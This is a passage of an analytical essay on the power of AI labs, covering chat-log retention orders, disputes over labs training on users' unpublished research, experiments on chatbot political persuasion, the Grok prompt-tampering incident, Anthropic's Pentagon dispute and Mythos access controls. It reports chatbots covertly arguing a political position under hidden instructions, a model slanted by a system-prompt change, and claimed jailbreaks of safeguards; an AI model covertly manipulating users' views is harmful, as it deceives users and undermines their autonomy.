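The best-known outside demand for chat records came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the model reproduced them. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have erased, including chats users had deleted. That duty ended in September. Wang then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

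The people who wrote those conversations were not parties to the case, and most had no connection to it. Removing their names only partly protects them. A colleague might still recognize a nurse from a chat in which she mentions her tremor and describes her hospital. The case also shows that a court can, at a few days' notice, suspend a lab's promise to delete data.

Governments appear to have asked for much less. Forbes reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and had provided information from 132 accounts. Those numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they are old and leave out any data OpenAI shared without being asked. Its terms let it share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its policies.

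The known leaks have been fairly small. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In November 2025 an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, took the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's business users, but no conversations. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta reportedly followed faulty instructions from an AI agent, which briefly exposed sensitive data to other employees. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could have made the same mistake. A thief who obtained a lab's chat records in bulk could search them as easily as the lab can.

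### Buckmaster and the Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026, two groups of researchers found that a lab had announced a result very close to unpublished work they had been entering into its products.

One dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether they can break down, with speeds growing without limit, was one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, were working on closely related questions. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says that they worked for almost a year, used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on August 15.

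OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, by the company's account, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

Buckmaster put out a statement shortly before OpenAI announced the proof. He had asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on or had access to the Codex sessions containing all of the pair's drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data, and that he was "not accusing anyone of anything".

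OpenAI's position hardened within two days. On September 8 it denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but the project had been running for most of a year, and the statement doesn't cover the earlier drafts.

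Outsiders can check the proof because OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but they cannot check what the model learned from. In December 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models marked items about OpenAI's training data "Not disclosed" in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

Comparing the methods doesn't settle it either. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says its model solved the related Euler problem by completely different means. Similarity would be weak evidence of copying anyway, because Buckmaster credits the underlying approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. In the essay *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future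 of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher complains that the proof lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers can't tell where the strategy came from.

The rumour alone may explain what OpenAI did. Willison suspects that the company heard AI had solved some famous problems and saw a chance to show off its new model. He calculates that the agents' output would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading released model at the time. If he is right, OpenAI won the race with compute, and no privacy setting would have helped Buckmaster.

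Notebookcheck describes a similar complaint from another mathematician, Thom. He calls an earlier OpenAI denial dishonest in hindsight because, in his view, it addressed only direct access. Thom had switched off training on June 29, but users cannot verify that OpenAI follows that setting, and it does not apply to earlier chats.

### The Copenhagen team and Anthropic's enzyme

Anthropic faced a similar suspicion that month. It announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude.

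According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms, which allow training on the chats of people who agree to it. Perhaps Anthropic was referring only to the kind of account the Copenhagen team used, or only to that particular model.

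Both labs denied that their staff had looked at the researchers' files, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. An independent auditor with access to the training records could search them for the disputed drafts, which would settle at least whether the labs trained on them. Until then, researchers have to rely on the word of labs that now compete with them for discoveries.

### Does user data lock in an advantage?

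User data would also give a lab market power if it led to models that rivals without the data could not match. An essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes a loop in which a company that knows more about its users can serve them better, which brings in more users and more data, until the company dominates.

An assistant that remembers someone's job, family and writing style gives better answers than a new one would, so a customer who switches loses that benefit. But OpenAI lets people export their data, and Google lets them import chats from rival assistants into Gemini. Moving a chat history is much easier than persuading friends to change social networks.

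Businesses may find it harder to leave a lab. According to the R Street essay, companies that build on the labs' models all complain of high switching costs, though the essay gives no figures. A firm that has spent months adjusting its instructions and tests to one model would have to redo some of that work to switch to another.

The loop also depends on pooled data, which a lab uses to improve the model for everybody. Here the returns shrink quickly. Suppose a lab wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer, and opinion is about evenly split. With n ratings, the typical sampling error is

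0.5 / √n

With 10,000 ratings, the error is 0.5 percentage points. A rival with a million ratings reduces it to 0.05 points, an improvement that hardly matters. A large audience helps most with rare requests, and only if the lab can pick out the useful examples. If a topic comes up once in a million chats, a lab with a billion chats has 1,000 examples and an error of about 1.6 points, while a lab with ten million chats has 10 examples and an error of about 16 points.

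Labs can fill some of these gaps with synthetic data, meaning training material that AI models generate. Meta says it uses synthetic data when it has too little data or too much of one type. This probably works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It helps less with learning what a grieving or confused person wants from a conversation, and real users are still the best source for that.

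The labs' own histories are fairly strong evidence against the feedback-loop argument. Meta said in October 2025 that more than a billion people used its AI every month. If audience size were decisive, Meta would be far ahead of Anthropic, yet Karpf could plausibly describe Anthropic as winning the race. Musk's xAI also caught up with the leaders quickly, although it could learn from the posts on X. Anthropic became a leading lab while its policy was to train only on chats that people had volunteered.

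But Anthropic then changed that policy, presumably because it expected the extra data to be useful. Its new terms cover coding sessions as well as chats. A record of a programmer rejecting three attempts at a fix and accepting the fourth may teach a model more than thousands of requests for dinner recipes. If so, a lab with relatively few users who do difficult work could gain more from its data than Meta does from its billion users. That advantage may grow as people hand longer tasks to AI agents.

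Customers who dislike a lab's data terms can also leave. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, along with disappointing versions of its Opus model and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. This pressure comes mainly from businesses, because a hospital's lawyers will read the terms before signing, while the nurse probably accepted them without reading.

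## Can labs change what their users believe?

Amodei's warning that a lab could "brainwash" its customers is partly testable, and researchers have tested chatbots' persuasiveness on more than 90,000 people. Chatbots are very good at changing people's minds when discussing politics with them, but much worse when they have to hide what they are doing.

### Open persuasion

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, and rated the candidates on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of traditional campaign ads, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters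 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, a senior author of the study, said the difference arose because Americans already knew the candidates well, and people who have heard many arguments respond less to new ones. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, which published the study.

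*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The average conversation moved people's agreement by 9.4 points out of 100. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most effective settings would move agreement by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

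The most persuasive tactic was to give people a lot of facts. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. But the facts instruction also made models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time under others. Rand thinks that a model runs out of true facts and starts making up false ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, since a model explicitly told to fabricate information was no more convincing.

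*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. Speed and volume seem to explain most of the models' advantage. A model sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

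Those effects had also faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the models and to an undetectable level for the human persuaders. A lasting effect of 1.9 points is still quite impressive for a single short conversation.

### Hidden persuasion

The participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics, usually for money. A lab that wanted to influence someone who opened a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet would need an excuse to bring up politics.

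In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether their own chatbot could change users' political views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

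Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation with open persuasion shifted it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden version would have moved the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open version by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the data are also compatible with an effect of 3.7 points.

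This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers paid people to chat at least ten times a week and added economic news to the home screen. The arguments also had little effect when they did appear. They took up a median of 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise basic income saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

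The users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial check on labs. The check looks weak, though, because over the eight weeks these users trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

This is the most realistic experiment so far, and it should make people less worried about secret instructions. But it tested only one issue and a deliberately cautious instruction, and participants knew they were in a study. A lab could also train a model to be more persuasive.

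### Does knowing the user help?

Labs could use their chat records to gain political influence if personal data made chatbots much more persuasive, but the largest test found that it made little difference. In their *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender, party and other details. On average, this added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. In the American election study, the model tailored its arguments to each person's stated preferences, but *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that both research teams attributed the persuasion to the quantity of facts rather than to personalization.

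*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls the role of personalisation "decisive" and cites Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found that it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. A persuader who would otherwise succeed half the time would then succeed about 64% of the time. But this probably overstates the effect of the personal data. As *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the experiment, GPT-4 with demographic information outperformed human debaters, so some of the advantage may come from the model rather than the data.

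Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different type of person than the reader did worse than generic ones in both.

None of these experiments gave a model years of someone's private conversations, which a lab might have. Those conversations might reveal that a voter's mother is waiting for an operation, which a model can't learn from a few demographic facts. So the evidence suggests that tailoring messages to demographic facts adds little to their persuasiveness, but nobody yet knows how much tailoring them to private conversations would add.

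Data might be more useful for deciding whom to persuade. In the *Levers* experiments, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points, compared with an overall average of 9.4. A lab's records could show which users disagree, which are undecided and which live in a state with a close race. The lab could then try to persuade only those users, which would also make it harder to catch.

### How an owner can slant a model

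A lab can slant a model in training by rewarding the answers it prefers. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Slanting a model this way leaves no written instruction that someone could leak. Outsiders can use this method too, but they lack a lab's audience. The researchers made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having it draft at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model rated most convincing.

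The quickest method is to change the system prompt, which is text the company adds to a conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The change takes effect immediately and needs no training.

A lab can also influence where a model looks things up. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

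OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface and that ChatGPT itself does not behave this way. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, the consumer apps did refuse to choose, although Parikh said simple prompts got around this. There is no evidence that either company intended the result. Unintended slants could still matter. *I understand your perspective* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which likely voters changed their opinions after talking to a model that had not been told to persuade them.

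A lab could also influence users more subtly through what its assistant remembers about them. An assistant that remembers a user's worries about rent could bring up one party's housing policy and never mention the other's. An inspector who opened a new account would see nothing wrong, because the slant would appear only when the assistant had relevant memories of the user.

Labs can also decide which causes their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if two rival campaigns both depend on the best models, the labs could tilt the contest by helping only one side.

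### What happened to Grok in May 2025

The best-documented case of a political slant involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's lab xAI (now SpaceXAI). For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast's X account about a player's statistics. Musk had previously made similar accusations against South Africa's leaders.

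When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with "white genocide", it replied that xAI had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but this one was at least partly right. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that somebody had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), but did not say what had happened to the staff responsible. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

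xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed another instruction, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports.

Outsiders caught the May change within hours because it was clumsy and Grok was posting its answers in public. They might not notice a mild preference in private chats. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites research showing that people often miss advertisements worked into a chatbot's answers unless someone discloses them. Velez and colleagues suggest regular audits, in which outsiders ask a chatbot the same questions each time and check whether its answers become more political. Publishing the prompts helps only if the published version is complete, and in October 2026 Convovo's researchers reported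 finding additional hidden instructions in some of their Grok queries.

### How many votes could a lab move?

An invented example gives a sense of scale. If 10 million voters use a model, 20% of them discuss an election with it, and 3% of those change their vote, then

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 60,000 votes

The 20% figure is plausible. Сизов cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for election information. Since about half of American adults use chatbots, that is roughly 16% of users. The 3% figure is close to the result for open persuasion in the American experiment, where about 4% of participants reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

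A lab trying to do this secretly would probably get much less.

| Assumption added | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| Open persuasion, measured straight away | 60,000 |
| The persuasion is hidden, and so two-fifths as effective | 24,000 |
| A month passes before the election, and a third of the effect remains | 8,000 |
| An equally popular rival model leans the other way, half as strongly | 4,000 |
| Someone exposes the slant halfway through, so half the conversations never happen | 2,000 |

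The two-fifths figure is only a rough guide. It comes from Velez and colleagues' estimate for people who had an opening for the hidden arguments within a day of the final survey. The one-third figure comes from the American election study, and the last two rows are guesses. A lab could avoid most of the fading by waiting until the final week.

A lab's staff could prevent it from changing any users' beliefs. Training a model to slant its answers would take people to design, run and check the training, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. They could object more easily if the company had publicly banned propaganda. But the Grok incident suggests that one person may be able to slant a model's answers by changing its prompt.

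Even 2,000 switched votes can decide a presidential election if they are in the right state. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, and George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But 2,000 switched votes scattered across the country would be unlikely to decide anything, so a lab would have to guess which state to target.

### Is this brainwashing?

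Brainwashing normally means replacing someone's outlook with another that they can't easily abandon. The experiments show a much milder effect, in which people shift somewhat on one question and then mostly return to their earlier view. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants every week and found no clear sign that the effect built up.

Amodei was worried about an assistant that someone talks to every day for years, and eight weeks is too short to rule out an effect over that time. Users' attachment to a chatbot might also affect how much it persuades them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues in which relationship-seeking chatbots had some effect on how attached people became. In the basic income experiment, hidden persuasion moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, but that difference could easily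 be due to chance.

A more immediate concern is people who ask a chatbot how to vote, because then the lab doesn't have to bring up the subject itself. This is still rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation.

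The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Nothing suggests that Anthropic preferred Bass, and the company says it works to prevent political bias in Claude. But if Anthropic had preferred Bass, Taylor would have had no practical way to find out.

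## How have labs fared in conflicts with governments and communities?

The results of labs' open conflicts with governments and towns are on record, whereas what a lab could do to its users is still partly guesswork. The most serious conflict began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for some lawful purposes.

### Anthropic and the defence department

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the defence department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

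Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to attack. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data.

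Both restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

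The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have military contracts, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute.

Under Secretary Emil Michael made the department's internal case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum, calling the company "hostile" and an unacceptable threat. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

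### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the department hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). OpenAI announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these terms covered everything Anthropic had wanted and a little more.

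The important difference was how the two companies expressed their limits. OpenAI's published contract language let the department use the company's models for all lawful purposes and tied the red lines largely to existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law did not address. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI also faced a public backlash, and within days Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced an amended deal with new assurances.

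The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* questions how OpenAI would enforce its contract terms. OpenAI said publicly that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but that it did not expect this to happen. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic's terms, since Anthropic could not watch what the department did either. A lab that ended a contract in protest might also be treated as Anthropic was for refusing to sign one.

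Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. The department was a new customer of OpenAI. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade groups also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Should a company be able to limit an army?

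Trump and Hegseth both argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, not "unelected tech executives." This is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who worries about labs as power brokers. Amodei was not elected, and if a lab's software is built into how an army plans its operations, a lab that can forbid some of those operations shares in military command.

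Michael offered two pieces of evidence that Anthropic wanted such a share. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer could reasonably object to having to call a software company in the middle of an attack. Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and noted that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to how it used Claude in the raid.

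The usual reply is that a supplier may refuse terms it dislikes, and the customer may go elsewhere. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it wanted. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the department but could not stop it from getting AI on the terms it wanted.

The reply gets weaker as the number of suppliers falls. Drug companies once refused, one after another, to sell their products for lethal injections. Each company was only declining a sale, but together they forced some American states to postpone lawful executions. If the three or four best labs all adopted Anthropic's red lines, or if one lab had a model far better than the rest, the department's complaint would be much stronger.

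The supplier's defence also leaves open who should set limits on military AI. In February, a group of organisations wrote to congressional committees that Americans should not have to rely on a private company to defend their constitutional rights, because "That is Congress's job" (quoted in Axios, *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 2026). Both sides of the dispute could in principle agree with this. If Congress banned autonomous killing and bulk surveillance by AI, "all lawful uses" would exclude both, and Anthropic would no longer need to refuse them.

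### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, California (August 27) | D.C. Circuit appeals court (September 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
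| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

Lin set aside the first designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond, and had no legal authority to make contractors boycott it.

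The appeals court read the 2018 law far more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority considered those intentions irrelevant because, in its view, the law covers anyone who might change a product so that it stops doing what the department needs. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model would shut down during an operation.

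The judges also looked at different parts of the technology. Lin focused on models the department already had. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a deployed model, and the department tests each new one before using it. The appeals court focused on the newer versions the military will want, since Anthropic decides how to train them. Both descriptions are accurate, and they suggest that a lab's power over a government customer comes largely from the customer's dependence on it for the next version, which could be much better.

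Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered intentional subversion and deception, not an honest supplier openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation. Her warning seems right. Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the department could probably designate any of them.

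As a result, the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Michael has said that Anthropic is still a designated risk even though a federal judge ruled against the label (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

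Neither side got what it wanted in February. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer. The department found another supplier on terms it could accept, but failed to make Anthropic give in or to cut it off from the rest of the economy. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It took in far more than that in the third quarter alone, so the loss would have been serious but survivable, whereas a smaller lab might well have accepted the department's terms.

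### Who could use Mythos?

During the court case, Anthropic was also deciding who could use its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about forty other organisations that maintain important software.

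Anthropic chose the partners itself. It briefed senior officials at several agencies first, but no law required it to ask anyone's permission. It had a good reason to restrict access, since a general release could have helped many criminals. But the choice gave some companies a head start over others. JPMorgan Chase searched its own systems with a tool that banks outside the programme could not buy. Three of the partners were also Anthropic's main cloud suppliers.

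The government also wanted Mythos. Lin cites reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it that spring. The National Security Agency is part of the defence department, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its supply chain. Amodei also had talks at the White House on April 17, which Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

In June the government took control of access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require one company to get a licence for a particular item without first writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its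 own foreign employees.

An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

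The letter applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities. The models were the lab's best products, and it had millions of customers. The government had not published the letter.

About two weeks later, Lutnick partly relented and let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic had drawn up the list of who could use its most capable model in April, but by the end of June it needed the government's approval for such a list.

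Amodei could hardly object to the general idea, since he proposed that same month that the government be able to block a release because of the risk of cyberattacks. But his proposal relied on independent testing under a published law, while the Commerce Department relied on a rival account of one jailbreak and a power not known to have been used on an AI model before. Officials who can stop a model in this way can also stop a harmless one because its owner has annoyed them. Lin's findings about the February orders make that possibility hard to dismiss, although nothing public suggests that officials acted for that reason in June.

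### Saline Township

Towns have far less power than the federal government, but labs need a town's permission to build there. The best-known conflict over this took place in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan.

In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked a Michigan township to rezone about 575 acres for a datacenter. The township board refused in September. Within days, the developer and the landowners sued, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding datacenters. State law does not let a township ban a type of land use altogether if there is a demonstrated need for it nearby. The board faced an expensive case that it could lose, and it settled in October. The settlement allowed the datacenter, with limits on noise and water use, and required the developer to pay about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and other local projects.

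Later that month, OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site would be part of Stargate, OpenAI's datacenter programme, with more than a gigawatt of capacity. OpenAI had not sued anyone. A lab that rents its compute can get a datacenter built over a township's objections without taking part in the court case, and residents who dislike the result can't respond by withdrawing their business, because they are not the lab's customers.

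The township did gain binding payments and limits by refusing. But the developer could treat the $14 million as a minor expense on a project that costs billions, while the township had to weigh the cost of a trial against a small public budget.

Other communities have stopped projects entirely. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon in August 2025. The next month, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis just before a council vote it was expected to lose, and in October Microsoft dropped its plan for a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. According to Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, local opposition helped block $18 billion of American datacenter projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025.

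These victories mostly move datacenters to other sites. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the same region, and Tucson's developer kept trying to build on land outside the city. Each town can refuse only for itself, so a company needs to find just one that is willing. Refusals would limit a lab's compute if they became so common that suitable land with a power supply became scarce. They already cause delays, and a year's delay matters a lot to a lab that leads its rivals by a few months.

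### Money in politics

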